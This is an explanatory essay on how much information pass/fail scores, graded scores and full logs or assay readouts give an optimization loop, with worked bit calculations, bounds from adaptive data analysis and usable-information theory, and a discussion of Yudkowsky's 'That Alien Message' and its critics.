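# How much a single detailed real-world outcome tells an optimizer, compared with a score

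## What is the difference between a score and a full observation of the same trial?

An outcome-scored loop is a procedure that proposes a candidate design, tries it in the world, and uses the result to choose later candidates or the final one. The candidate can be a computer program, a protein, a drug molecule or a business plan. In many recent systems, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to write more text, including code, proposes the candidates. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information in bits, can be used to study how much such a loop can gain from each attempt. The gain depends heavily on whether the attempt returns only a score or a record of what happened.

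Suppose a model has to write a program that reads 5,000 shipping records and adds up the weight sent to each country. A test machine runs the program, which fails partway through. The machine could return only the word "failed", or it could return everything it recorded about the same run. The full record shows that the program handled 3,112 records in 0.8 seconds, then stopped at line 41 when it tried to convert an empty weight field to a number. It also shows that one country appeared twice in the totals under two spellings. The word "failed" gives the model almost no indication of which part to change, while the full record points to two specific repairs and suggests that much of the rest of the program works.

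A model proposes an enzyme variant that should work at 60°C, and a laboratory makes and tests it. The score is just "failed". The full readout might show that the cells made plenty of the protein, that it worked well at 40°C, and that its activity collapsed above 52°C. A biochemist would take that as a hint to make the molecule more stable without changing the part that carries out the reaction.

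A trial is one real-world test whose result goes back to the optimization loop. The generator is the model that proposes the candidates. A score is a single number or pass/fail mark that summarizes a trial. A rich outcome is the full observation from the trial, such as a log, an assay readout (the measurements from a laboratory test) or an execution trace (the step-by-step record of what a program or agent did). If a laboratory tests 96 variants on one plate and sends all the results back together, we count that as one trial with many measurements.

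The software in *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the score from the rest of the observation. It improves any candidate that can be written as text. An evaluator takes a candidate *x* and returns a pair, *f(x) = (s(x), ι(x))*, where *s(x)* is the score and *ι(x)* is "side information": error messages, program output, running time, results for each test case, or rendered images. The generator reads the side information in a separate reflection step before it proposes the next candidate. Side information is optional, so the same evaluator can also return the score alone. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the score alone shows that a candidate failed but not why. They add that you cannot give a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed) to a Bayesian optimizer, a statistical method that picks its next candidate from earlier scores.

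They also compare side information to a gradient, which a numerical optimizer uses to choose which way to move. The comparison is loose because any algorithm that can do the arithmetic can get a direction from a gradient, while a stack trace helps only a reader who can work out from it what went wrong.

The term "one-bit experiment" is ambiguous because it can refer to the question an experiment answers or to the observations it records. *What does it mean that an experiment is high bit*, an exploratory forum post, treats an experiment as a setup, a set of recorded observations and a set of questions. In its example, a researcher trains a neural network to find out whether a certain training method leaves most of the network's weights at zero. The question has a yes/no answer, but the researcher ends up with all the weights and can examine them later with other questions in mind. So "one-bit"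 usually describes the question. An experiment can also be poor in observations, if the setup produces few useful ones or nobody records them, and later analysis can't make up for that.

### Bits, with a coin and a die

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A result that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so unlikely results carry more information and near-certain results carry almost none. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so seeing the roll gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

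Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. It measures how uncertain someone is about a result before seeing it. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the information theorist David MacKay's textbook, MacKay (2003), gives the entropy as

*H₂(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))*

The result of a coin flip carries 1 bit of information on average if the coin is fair, and less as the coin becomes more predictable, falling towards zero. A pass/fail mark works the same way. If one candidate in ten passes, the mark carries 0.47 bits on average. If one in a hundred passes, it carries about 0.08 bits, because the rare pass would give about 6.6 bits but the usual result is a failure, which was already expected and so adds little information.

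A pass/fail score carries at most one bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and less if most candidates get similar scores.

Entropy measures how uncertain a message is, which is a different matter from how much the message reveals about something else. That second quantity is mutual information: how many bits, on average, one quantity reveals about another. To compute it, take the uncertainty about the thing of interest before the message and subtract the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

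*I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)*

Here *X* is the thing of interest and *Y* is the message. Let *X* be the roll of a hidden die, with its 2.58 bits of entropy. A helper who has seen it reports only whether it is a six. One time in six the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. The other five times out of six, five faces remain possible, which leaves log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The average remainder is 1.93 bits, so the report was worth 0.65. Other reports about the same roll are worth more or less:

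| What the helper reports | Entropy of the report (bits) | What it reveals about the hidden roll (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the roll is a six | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Whether the roll is odd or even | 1 | 1 |
| The face itself | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| The face of a different die | 2.58 | 0 |

In a die roll, the face is like a full observation and the answer to "Is it a six?" is like a score. Anyone who knows the face can answer the question, but the answer reveals the face only when it is yes. Likewise, a full record of a trial holds at least as much information as any score computed from it.

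The last row shows a risk in real loops, where *X* is whatever information the generator needs to choose well, such as which change would make the program work. A log full of timestamps and memory addresses can have very high entropy and still leave *X* about as uncertain as before.

### Measuring improvement in bits

Bits can also measure how far a loop has progressed. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that the optimizer likes at least as much as the one it achieved. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20 bits. The later post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which counts as 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. It also replaces the count of outcomes with a probability distribution over what would happen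 if the optimizer did nothing or took some default action.

For loops, it helps to use a version of the measure that allows for uncertain results. Bits of optimization are then the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the loop raises the probability of a target outcome over a stated baseline. This matches the older measure when the final result is certain to meet the target.

The measured amount of optimization depends on the baseline. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so against a baseline of coin flips a correct answer represents 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Yet a few lines of code can produce one without any trials. Yudkowsky replied that the task is easy because the solver sees the short program at once, and that it would be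 very hard for someone guessing at random against a black-box checker. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the choice of default distribution essentially the whole problem.

For a loop, a natural baseline is the blind success probability, which is the chance that the candidate the generator would submit with a single attempt and no feedback meets the target. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,024, and after some trials the loop settles on a final candidate that passes 1 time in 4. Success is now 256 times more likely, which is 8 bits of optimization. Those 8 bits measure what the trials added, since the 1/1,024 already reflects what the generator learned in training. For a strong generator on a familiar task, the blind success probability might be close to one, leaving little for feedback to add.

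### Few trials, little optimization?

Another objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* was that the measure leaves out the number of trials. The commenter preferred to judge optimization processes by cost, time and trials, partly because people can calculate these without knowing anything about the unexplored part of the search space. This is a fair point, since a laboratory can count the enzyme variants it has tested even though nobody can say exactly how improbable a good enzyme is.

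Real trials are also slow and expensive. A round of laboratory work can take weeks, and a field trial of a new crop takes a season. Even so, allowing a loop only a few trials may not prevent it from optimizing more than a little if its generator is capable. It would be convenient if it did, because an outsider can set and check a budget of trials.

A small number of trials implies that a loop learned little only if each result contains little information. Twenty pass/fail trials return at most twenty bits, but if each trial returns a log, the number of trials doesn't show how much information came back. Inferring a limit on optimization from a limit on information also requires assuming that each bit yields a fixed amount of optimization, which needs its own argument. Even then, the limit applies only to improvement over the blind choice. A loop whose generator starts out strong can produce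 an excellent design after very few trials, even if it learned almost nothing from them.

An example from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the first assumption look doubtful. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a way of training models, a model works through a long attempt and receives one mark at the end for getting the answer right or wrong. Patel compares this with an entrepreneur starting another company. People credit her with hard-won experience, but very little of that experience comes from the one bit of information about whether her previous company succeeded.

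Suppose a founder gave her first company a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. Learning only that it failed would give her about 0.15 bits of information. But she also saw which customers came back and which never answered, what the product cost to build compared with the plan, how long the money lasted, and which of her early hires she would hire again. If she does better with her second company, it will be mostly because of details like these, all of which came from a single trial.

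Counting her company as a single trial could be unfair. A company that runs for three years contains thousands of small tests, including sales calls that each succeed or fail. If those count as trials, her experience is no longer a remarkable case of learning from one attempt. I think this objection is correct about the count, but it doesn't make the inference valid.

Anyone who sets a budget of trials will count the large, visible ones, such as companies or laboratory plates, but not the small tests inside them.

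The example's weaker point is that its learner is human. Patel himself says it is unclear what the machine-learning equivalent of her kind of learning would be. An obvious candidate is a generator that reads the log of its last attempt before proposing the next one, but experiments would have to show whether it can learn from a log anything like what she learned from three years of running a company.

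## How much can pass/fail results improve a loop's final choice?

If each trial returns only a pass or a fail, the number of trials provably limits how much feedback can improve the final choice. How tight the limit is depends on what a pass means.

By the entropy formula given earlier, a pass/fail result carries 1 bit on average at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.08 bits at 1%, and only about 0.011 bits at 0.1%, where almost every result is the expected failure. At a 0.1% pass rate, a loop needs about 88 trials to collect 1 bit.

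People encounter this when they train language models on pass/fail rewards. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models that attempted each software or mathematics problem eight times. By their calculation, a group of attempts with four passes carries 1 bit per attempt, a group with two passes 0.81 bits, and a group with one pass 0.54 bits. Their training method learns by comparing successes with failures, so it discards any group in which all eight attempts get the same result. If the true pass rate is 12.5%, about a third of the groups are discarded, and by the same formula, 92% are discarded if the rate is 1%.

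Zhu and colleagues' remedy was to change the difficulty. If most attempts at a problem failed, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt, and if most passed, they restarted it partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. They don't report repeats with different random seeds, so luck may explain part of the gap, though all four models they trained showed a speed-up.

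A laboratory can similarly test enzyme variants at 50°C if almost none survive at 60°C. More variants then pass and each pass/fail result carries more information, but a pass no longer means that the variant meets the target. This difference greatly affects how much the results can improve the loop's final choice.

### Counting the possible histories

A limit on the final choice has to cover the best choice that any sequence of pass/fail results could lead to. Entropy doesn't give this limit because it is an average, but counting the possible sequences is enough.

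Let *b* be the blind success probability of the best candidate the generator could choose. It reflects what the generator doesn't know about the world, such as which designs work. Suppose for now that the generator makes no random choices.

1. Before the first trial there are no results, so the generator proposes one particular candidate.
2. That trial returns a pass or a fail, so there are at most two possible second candidates. After two trials there are at most four histories of results, and after *T* trials at most 2^*T*.
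3. Each history leads to one final candidate. Someone who knew the generator perfectly could therefore write down, before any trial took place, a list of at most 2^*T* candidates that the loop might deliver.
4. Each candidate on the list meets the target with probability at most *b*, since the generator could have chosen it blind. The loop succeeds only if the history that actually occurs leads to a candidate that works, so its chance of success is at most the sum of the chances on the list.

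In symbols, if *x_h* is the final candidate after history *h*, then

*P(success) = Σ_h P(h occurs and x_h meets the target) ≤ Σ_h P(x_h meets the target) ≤ 2^T · b*

If the generator makes random choices, the inequality holds for every possible outcome of the random draws, so it also holds on average. *T* pass/fail results give at most *T* bits of optimization, measured against the best blind choice.

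If a blind choice succeeds with probability 2^-40 (about one in 1.1 trillion), 20 pass/fail trials can raise the final choice's probability of success to at most 2^20 × 2^-40 = 2^-20 (about one in a million).

A guessing argument also shows that the factor can't exceed 2^*T*. A generator without feedback could replace the *T* trial results with coin flips and otherwise proceed exactly as the loop would. The flips match the real results with probability 2^-*T*, and when they do, the generator produces the same final candidate as the loop. So the best strategy without feedback succeeds at least 2^-*T* times as often as the loop.

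The baseline has to be the best blind choice, which may differ from the generator's usual first guess. Suppose a generator can propose a design that works half the time but always starts with one that rarely works. A single meaningless result could make it switch to the better design, raising its success rate by far more than a factor of two even though the result gave it no information.

### When a pass means that the target was met

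The ceiling is much lower if each trial tests the target itself without error and the loop may deliver only a candidate that has passed.

Such a loop might as well stop at its first pass. Every result before then is a failure, so the second candidate is whatever the generator proposes after one failure, the third is whatever it proposes after two, and so on. This gives a single list of *T* candidates instead of a branching tree. The loop can succeed only if at least one candidate on the list meets the target. The chance of that is at most *T* × *b*, so the gain is at most log₂ *T* bits.

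For 20 trials and a blind success probability of 2^-40, the ceiling is now 20 × 2^-40, or about 2^-35.7 (one in 55 billion). Allowing the loop to deliver an untested candidate after 20 failures would add only one more to the 20 candidates it could deliver.

The general ceiling for 20 pass/fail marks is about 52,000 times higher than this. A lock with 40 on/off switches and one correct setting shows why. A blind guess opens it with probability 2^-40. If each trial sets all the switches and reports whether the lock opens, 20 trials rule out at most 20 of the 1.1 trillion settings. If each trial instead reports whether one chosen switch is in the right position, every mark halves the number of settings that remain. After 20 trials, the loop has found the correct positions of 20 switches and must guess the other 20, so it opens the lock with probability 2^-20, which equals the general ceiling.

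Programmers often use halving tests. Suppose a program worked last month but fails now, and one of the 1,024 changes made since then broke it. Testing the version halfway through shows which half contains the bad change, and repeating this on the remaining changes finds it in ten tests. A programmer who instead undoes one change at a time and checks whether the program works again also gets ten pass/fail results from ten tests, but has about a 1% chance of finding the bad change.

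Halving the possibilities with each test requires knowing how to split them. Version history is easy to split because the changes come in order. Proteins are usually harder, since the effect of changing one amino acid often depends on the others, and no test measures whether position 87 is "right" on its own. For such targets, the lower ceiling may be closer to what a loop can achieve. But if a loop can choose its own tests, including tests of partial success, the only ceiling that applies is 2^*T*.

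### Scores with more than two levels

If a score has *k* possible values, each trial splits the histories *k* ways instead of two. There are at most *k*^*T* histories, so the loop gains at most log₂ *k* bits per trial. With the same 20 trials and the same blind success probability of 2^-40, the ceilings are:

| What each trial returns | Largest possible factor | Largest gain (bits) | Ceiling on success |
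|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 2^-40 |
| Whether the target was met (the loop delivers only a candidate that passed) | 20 | 4.3 | 2^-35.7 |
| Pass or fail on any test | 2^20 | 20 | 2^-20 |
| Pass, fail or no result | 3^20 | 31.7 | 2^-8.3 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101^20 | 40 | 1 |

In the last row, the formula allows a gain of 133 bits, but the largest possible gain is 40 bits because a probability can't exceed 1. Seven trials with such a score are therefore enough to make the formula's ceiling too high to be useful.

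If a test sometimes crashes and the loop can see that it crashed, "no result" becomes a third outcome besides pass and fail. This could in principle raise the chance of success from one in a million to about one in 300.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove the one-trial version of this result for computer security. They show that one observation with *k* possible values multiplies an eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret by at most *k*, whatever the secret is. The same limit holds if the eavesdropper may guess several times or only has to come close, so the result suits design problems, which usually have many acceptable answers.

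Their work also shows that if a pass/fail mark is wrong with probability *e* (at most one half), the largest factor falls from 2 to 2(1 − *e*). For a test that is wrong one time in ten, the largest factor is 1.8, or 0.85 bits. If the errors in different trials are independent, 20 such trials allow about 17 bits instead of 20.

Issa and colleagues mainly study information that leaks by accident. In one attack they cite, the timing of keystrokes sent over an encrypted connection cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits. A test machine that stops at the first error can also leak information through timing. The time to failure shows roughly how far the test got, so a loop that can measure that time in effect gets a graded score.

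A single number can hold far more than one bit. Suppose the lock with 40 switches displays a total that includes 1 if the first switch is right, 2 if the second is, 4 if the third is, and so on, doubling each time. One trial then reveals the whole setting, because every combination of right and wrong switches gives a different total. Many programs store a score as a 64-bit number, which is large enough to hold this total. So a loop that receives only a score may still receive more than one bit per trial, and anyone applying the 2^*T* ceiling has to check how many values the score can take.

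Batch tests make the number of possible results grow even faster. A plate of 96 variants, each marked pass or fail, counts as one trial but has 2^96 possible results, so the exponent in the ceiling has to count individual marks instead of trials. Even if a pass means that the target was met, 20 plates cover 1,920 candidates, which allows almost 11 bits, compared with 4.3 for 20 single-candidate trials.

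Real scores usually carry much less information than their number of levels allows. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving language models written feedback on each step of their reasoning, points out that a reward can't provide more information about the correction a model needs than the reward's own entropy, and that attempts with different mistakes can get the same score. For example, a program that passes seven out of ten tests could have any of 120 different sets of three failures. Extra levels help only if they separate cases that call for different changes.

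There is some evidence that finer grading, though it raises the ceiling, doesn't always improve the final result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a model for writing programs: a single pass/fail mark, and the share of tests that the program passed. The graded reward gave faster progress early in training. By the end, the model trained with it did slightly better than the pass/fail model when given one attempt at a problem and worse when given many, and the two models had learned to solve nearly the same training problems. The paper studies training a model's weights, so a generator that reads its earlier scores before choosing a new candidate might use the extra levels better.

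### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling is a multiple of the blind success probability, but it does not determine how large that probability is. If a generator has a one-in-four chance of success without feedback, the ceiling reaches 1 after only two pass/fail results.

The blind success probability depends on the generator's training, the task description, and any calculation the generator does for itself. If it spends a week simulating a molecule between two trials, the simulation doesn't count as feedback, because no information has come back from the real molecule. The fair baseline is then a blind generator that gets the same week of computing. The loop could improve by much more than *T* bits over a generator that answers at once.

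Issa and colleagues split their bound in the same way, into the chance of guessing the secret without any observation and the factor by which the observation can raise that chance. The system's designer can control only the factor. Likewise, someone who decides how many trials a loop gets and what they return controls only the factor, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit a capable system.

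The blind success probability is also hard to measure. At 2^-40, seeing one success would take about a trillion blind attempts, more than a real experiment can run. The 20-trial example assumes a figure to make the arithmetic clear. For an actual protein or drug, nobody would know whether the probability was 2^-40 or 2^-10, and at 2^-10 ten halving tests would be enough.

### The same count in statistics and optimization

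Statisticians use this argument to keep false findings rare when researchers reuse a holdout set, which is data set aside to check their conclusions. Each answer from the holdout set influences the next hypothesis, so researchers can end up with patterns that exist only in that sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with simulated data whose labels were random, so that no method could truly predict them more than 50% of the time. A common procedure that used the holdout set twice, first to choose variables and then to check the result, appeared to be over 63% accurate.

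Their first safeguard is a bound on description length, the number of bits needed to write down all the answers the researcher has seen. If *k* bits are enough, there are at most 2^*k* possible sets of answers, and so at most 2^*k* analyses that the researcher might run next. If each of these would mislead with probability at most *β* on fresh data, the one she runs misleads with probability at most 2^*k* × *β*. The ceiling for a pass/fail loop is the same bound, with "meets the target" in place of "misleads". In the simulation, the procedure took a yes/no answer from the holdout set for each of 10,000 variables. That makes the factor 2^10,000, so the bound is too weak to rule out the failure of the holdout check.

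Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to ask more questions safely. Their SparseValidate algorithm answers yes/no questions about the holdout set but stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers, which leaves far fewer possible histories. A loop with up to 20 trials that stops after its second pass has 1 possible history with no passes, 20 with one and 190 with two. These 211 histories allow 7.7 bits instead of 20. A loop that stops after its first pass has 21 histories, which match the earlier list of 20 candidates plus the untested one. The same calculation therefore gives both the low ceiling for success tests and the high one for halving tests, and the ceilings differ because of how many passes the loop can receive.

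According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper from the same group, Blum and Hardt used the length of the record to design a leaderboard for public machine-learning competitions that stays accurate even though competitors adjust their entries after seeing their scores.

In optimization theory, the usual question runs the other way: how many queries does an algorithm need to reach a given accuracy? Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, answer it for convex functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped. The algorithm looks for the lowest point by asking an "oracle" about the function at one place after another. They pick *N* functions whose low points lie so far apart that no single answer is good enough for two of them. An algorithm that does well on all *N* must in effect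 find out which one it has been given, and that takes about log₂ *N* bits. If each reply carries at most *C* bits and the algorithm may fail with probability *δ*, the number of queries must satisfy

*T ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ N − 1) / C*

With *N* equally likely functions, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*, so the formula can be compared directly with the lock. For 2^40 possibilities, one-bit replies and a failure rate of one in four, the formula gives a minimum of 29 queries. Counting histories gives a minimum of 40, since 39 marks would allow at most a 50% chance of success. The formula is weaker here because it uses average information (mutual information) instead of the number of histories. But it also covers noisy replies that can take any value on a continuous scale, where there are infinitely many histories to count.

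Raginsky and Rakhlin also find diminishing returns when the replies contain ordinary random noise, because each query gives less information as the algorithm nears the function's lowest point. Halving the permitted error then doubles their lower bound on the number of queries for functions that curve steeply enough everywhere, and quadruples it for a broader class of convex functions. If every query removed the same amount of uncertainty, as in a halving search, halving the permitted error would add only a fixed number of queries.

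## How much of a log or an assay readout is usable information?

The ceilings for pass/fail trials come from counting the possible results, but a log has so many possible results that its ceiling is too high to be useful. A two-megabyte log file holds 16 million binary digits, so under the formula a single trial could raise the chance of success by a factor of up to 2^16,000,000. No loop learns close to 16 million useful bits from one failed run, because most of a log has no bearing on what to try next.

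### Size, entropy and relevance

The entropy of a log or assay readout is often far smaller than the number of bits it takes up in storage. Suppose a program prints "record processed" each time it finishes a record, and crashes before finishing the 100,000th. The log can run to 1.7 megabytes, but anyone who knows the program can predict everything about it except its length. There are 100,000 possible lengths, so the entropy is at most about 17 bits.

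Now suppose the program also prints a random 128-bit identifier on each line. A log of nearly full length then has almost 13 million bits of entropy, since nobody can predict the identifiers, but they contain no information about why the program crashed. The loop benefits only from the mutual information between the record and the facts that determine which candidate would work.

If *X* is those facts and *Y* is the record, their mutual information, *I(X; Y)*, can't exceed the entropy of either. For example, if a program needs one of 1,024 equally likely repairs, no log, however long, can give more than 10 bits about which one.

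A record can also be full of patterns that are irrelevant to the task. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate the part of a dataset that looks random to an observer with limited computing power from the structure that such an observer can learn. Configuration files full of random keys and hashes have high entropy but almost nothing to learn, and so does an animal photograph with its pixels shuffled. Their measure, epiplexity, is the size of the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the computing limit. They stress that it does not measure whether the structure matters for a particular task. For example, a laboratory's temperature log might closely follow the building's heating cycle, and a model could learn that cycle without learning anything about which enzyme works.

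### What a score leaves out

Let *S* be a score that someone calculates from the record, so that having both is no better than having the record alone. The chain rule of information theory lets us count the information in two steps, first what the score reveals and then what the rest of the record adds:

*I(X; Y) = I(X; S) + I(X; Y | S)*

The last term is the average number of bits that the full record adds for someone who already knows the score. It can't be negative, which gives

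*I(X; S) ≤ I(X; Y)*

No calculation on a record can increase the information it carries about something else, a result called the data processing inequality. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, no information is lost if the calculation is reversible, as with the lock that displayed a weighted total of its 40 switches. A score also keeps all of the record's relevant information if everything it leaves out is irrelevant.

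The inequality assumes that the score depends only on the record, which often isn't true of automatic graders. Suppose a program prints the total 4,117 and a grader compares it with a secret correct answer. A log of only the program's run, however detailed, contains the number but doesn't show whether it is right, so the pass/fail mark carries information that the log lacks. A loop that returns both avoids the problem, since the two together contain at least as much information as either alone.

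### One plate, 100 candidates

A laboratory tests 100 candidates on a single plate. Based on earlier plates, each has an 8% chance of being a hit. By the entropy formula, each pass/fail result carries 0.402 bits on average, so this one trial provides at most 100 × 0.402, or about 40 bits.

The plate reaches 40 bits only if the results are independent. Xie's lecture slides on information theory show that the entropy of several results together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and is lower whenever some results help predict others. If the plate holds ten groups of ten near-identical variants, and each group passes or fails together, the plate effectively gives only ten results, or about 4 bits.

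The laboratory might send back less than the full set of marks. For 100 independent candidates, the entropy of each possible report is:

| What the laboratory sends back | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Whether there was at least one hit | 0.003 |
| The number of hits | 3.5 |
| A pass or fail mark for every candidate | 40.2 |

Reporting only whether a plate of 100 candidates had a hit gives an optimizer almost no information, because such a plate almost always has one. The number of hits is more informative, but an optimizer that receives only this number still lacks the nearly 37 bits that identify which candidates succeeded.

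How many of the 40 bits are relevant depends on what the loop does next. If it only has to pick a working candidate from the plate, the marks are exactly what it needs. If it has to design a new molecule, the relevant part is what can be learned from the hits about how a molecule's structure relates to its activity. That could be much less than 40 bits, and experiments are needed to find out whether current models can extract it.

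Instruments usually return more than pass or fail. A plate reader might store the brightness of each well as a 16-bit number, or 1,600 bits for 100 wells. But if repeat measurements of the same sample vary so much that a chemist can tell only about eight levels apart, each reading contains at most about 3 bits of usable information, and the rest is mostly noise.

A contaminated reagent can reduce the relevant information to zero. Suppose the liquid added to every well contains something that stops all the enzymes from working. The plate reader still returns 100 numbers, each slightly different because of measurement noise, but none of them depends on which variant is in the well.

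The plate may at least reveal a bad reagent. At an 8% hit rate, 100 independent candidates would all fail by chance on only about one plate in 4,200. If reagents go bad more often than that, a plate with no hits is more likely to be caused by a bad reagent than by chance. A single failed candidate would give almost no warning. Laboratories also fill some wells with an enzyme they know works, so a failure there exposes the bad reagent directly. Either way, the failed plate tells the laboratory nothing about its variants.

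Contamination in only a few wells is harder to notice and can do more harm. A generator that treats the readings as accurate will discard some good variants.

### One faulty line in 1,024

A 1,024-line program always crashes because one line contains a fault, and each line is equally likely to be the faulty one. The result "failed" was certain in advance, so it carries no information. A stack trace that correctly identifies the faulty line carries log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, as much as ten tests that each rule out half of the remaining lines.

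If there was also a 1% chance that the program had no fault, the pass/fail mark would carry a little information. The chain rule then divides the total:

*0.08 bits from the mark + 0.99 × 10 bits from the trace = 9.98 bits*

The trace supplies 10 bits, but only when there is a fault to find, which is 99% of the time. The mark supplies less than a hundredth as much.

Real stack traces are less exact, because a program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused it. An empty field may enter the data on line 12 but cause no error until line 41, where the program fails to convert it to a number. If the trace narrows the fault to ten equally likely lines, it gives 6.7 bits. If it points to the right line half the time, and the rest of the time the fault is equally likely to be in any other line, it gives 4 bits.

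There may also be several ways to repair the faulty line. The programmer still has to find out whether an empty weight should count as zero, make the program skip the record, or stop it with a clear error message. A log that shows the faulty record may help with this choice, but a second run on the same input usually won't. If the program is deterministic, the second run produces the same trace, so by the chain rule it adds no information to the first.

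### What the reader can work out

These figures assume a reader who can make full use of the record. Shannon mutual information places no limit on the reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

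Their alternative measures how much a record improves the best predictions that a particular kind of reader can make:

1. Choose a set *V* of prediction methods, which represents everything the reader is able to do.
2. Find the method in *V* that best predicts *X* without the record. If a method gave the truth a probability of *p*, its penalty is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The lowest average penalty is *H_V(X)*.
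3. Do the same for methods that may use the record. The lowest average penalty is now *H_V(X | Y)*.
4. The usable information is the difference between the two:

*I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)*

If *V* includes every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the amount depends on what the model can extract. Suppose the 1,024 lines are spread evenly over eight files and the stack trace gives the exact location of the fault. A model that can extract the full location gets 10 bits. A model that can extract only the file name gets 3, and one that can't parse the format gets none.

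Xu and colleagues prove that if a record is independent of the facts, it contains no usable information about them for any reader. A more capable model can get more out of a stack trace, but it still can't learn about the variants from the plate with the contaminated reagent, because that plate's readout doesn't depend on the variants.

They also show that the data processing inequality fails for usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it lets the reader use text that was unusable before. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with this measure, describes the effect more cautiously, as making existing information more usable rather than creating new information.

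For a loop, preparing the record can therefore matter as much as collecting it. A crash report may list only memory addresses, which a debugging tool can translate into line numbers by looking them up in a table. A generator that already has the table but can't do the lookup gains up to 10 usable bits from the translation. Cutting a two-megabyte log down to the 20 lines before the crash can help in the same way if a model tends to miss information in long documents, even though the shorter log can't contain more Shannon information than the full one.

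A score is a processed version of the record, so a weak reader can find it more usable than the record. A model that can't interpret microscope images will learn more from "30% of the cells died" than from the images. An ideal reader never learns more from a score than from the full observation, but a real reader can, so it is safer to return both.

Xu and colleagues point out that usable information also depends on the direction of inference. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. Debugging can have a similar imbalance. It is easy to produce a crash by running the faulty program, but finding the fault from the crash may take days.

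In principle, a developer could measure how much information a given model can get from a log by comparing how well the model predicts the known causes of past failures with and without the log. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable with enough examples, as long as the set of prediction methods isn't too complex. Shannon information is much harder to estimate for something as complicated as a log. *Data Checklist* notes that, in practice, training may not find the best method that a type of model could use.

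The theory also assumes that the reader can ignore a record that doesn't help, so usable information is never negative. A real model might not ignore it. If a log contains a prominent warning unrelated to the crash, the model may attribute the crash to the warning and predict the cause less accurately than it would have without the log.

A high score on this test wouldn't necessarily mean the model is good. A model that could already guess the fault from the source code has little left to learn from the trace, so it may gain fewer bits than a weaker model even though its predictions are better.

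### Physics from three frames of video

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an ideal reader could get far more from a small record than people expect. It is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that delivers one bit per second, and they stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later.

The people in the story find that the bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. Neighbouring cells are similar, as in a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a grid updated step by step by simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid forces a major revision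 of the physics, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

The story leads up to Yudkowsky's claim that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He adds that the theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but it would be under consideration.

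He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is unrelated to some quantity gives no information about it. The same distinctions between size, entropy and mutual information apply to a log. He argues that the limits are so high that no human scientist comes close to them, and that people wrongly assume a limit is near what they are used to.

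A summary of the post in a later discussion thread, *SEQ RERUN That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that a large team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even this requires prior knowledge. Two frames give the apple's average speed between them but not its acceleration. Three frames give an acceleration, but any three positions fit a constant acceleration exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. The team could manage with fewer frames by assuming that the apple started from rest, but that assumption would have to come from outside the video.

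The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal accepts that the first few frames would be hugely informative. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might be enough to suggest that the world contains solid three-dimensional objects. Later frames quickly become less informative, since the 21st frame of a steady fall reveals little that the first 20 didn't.

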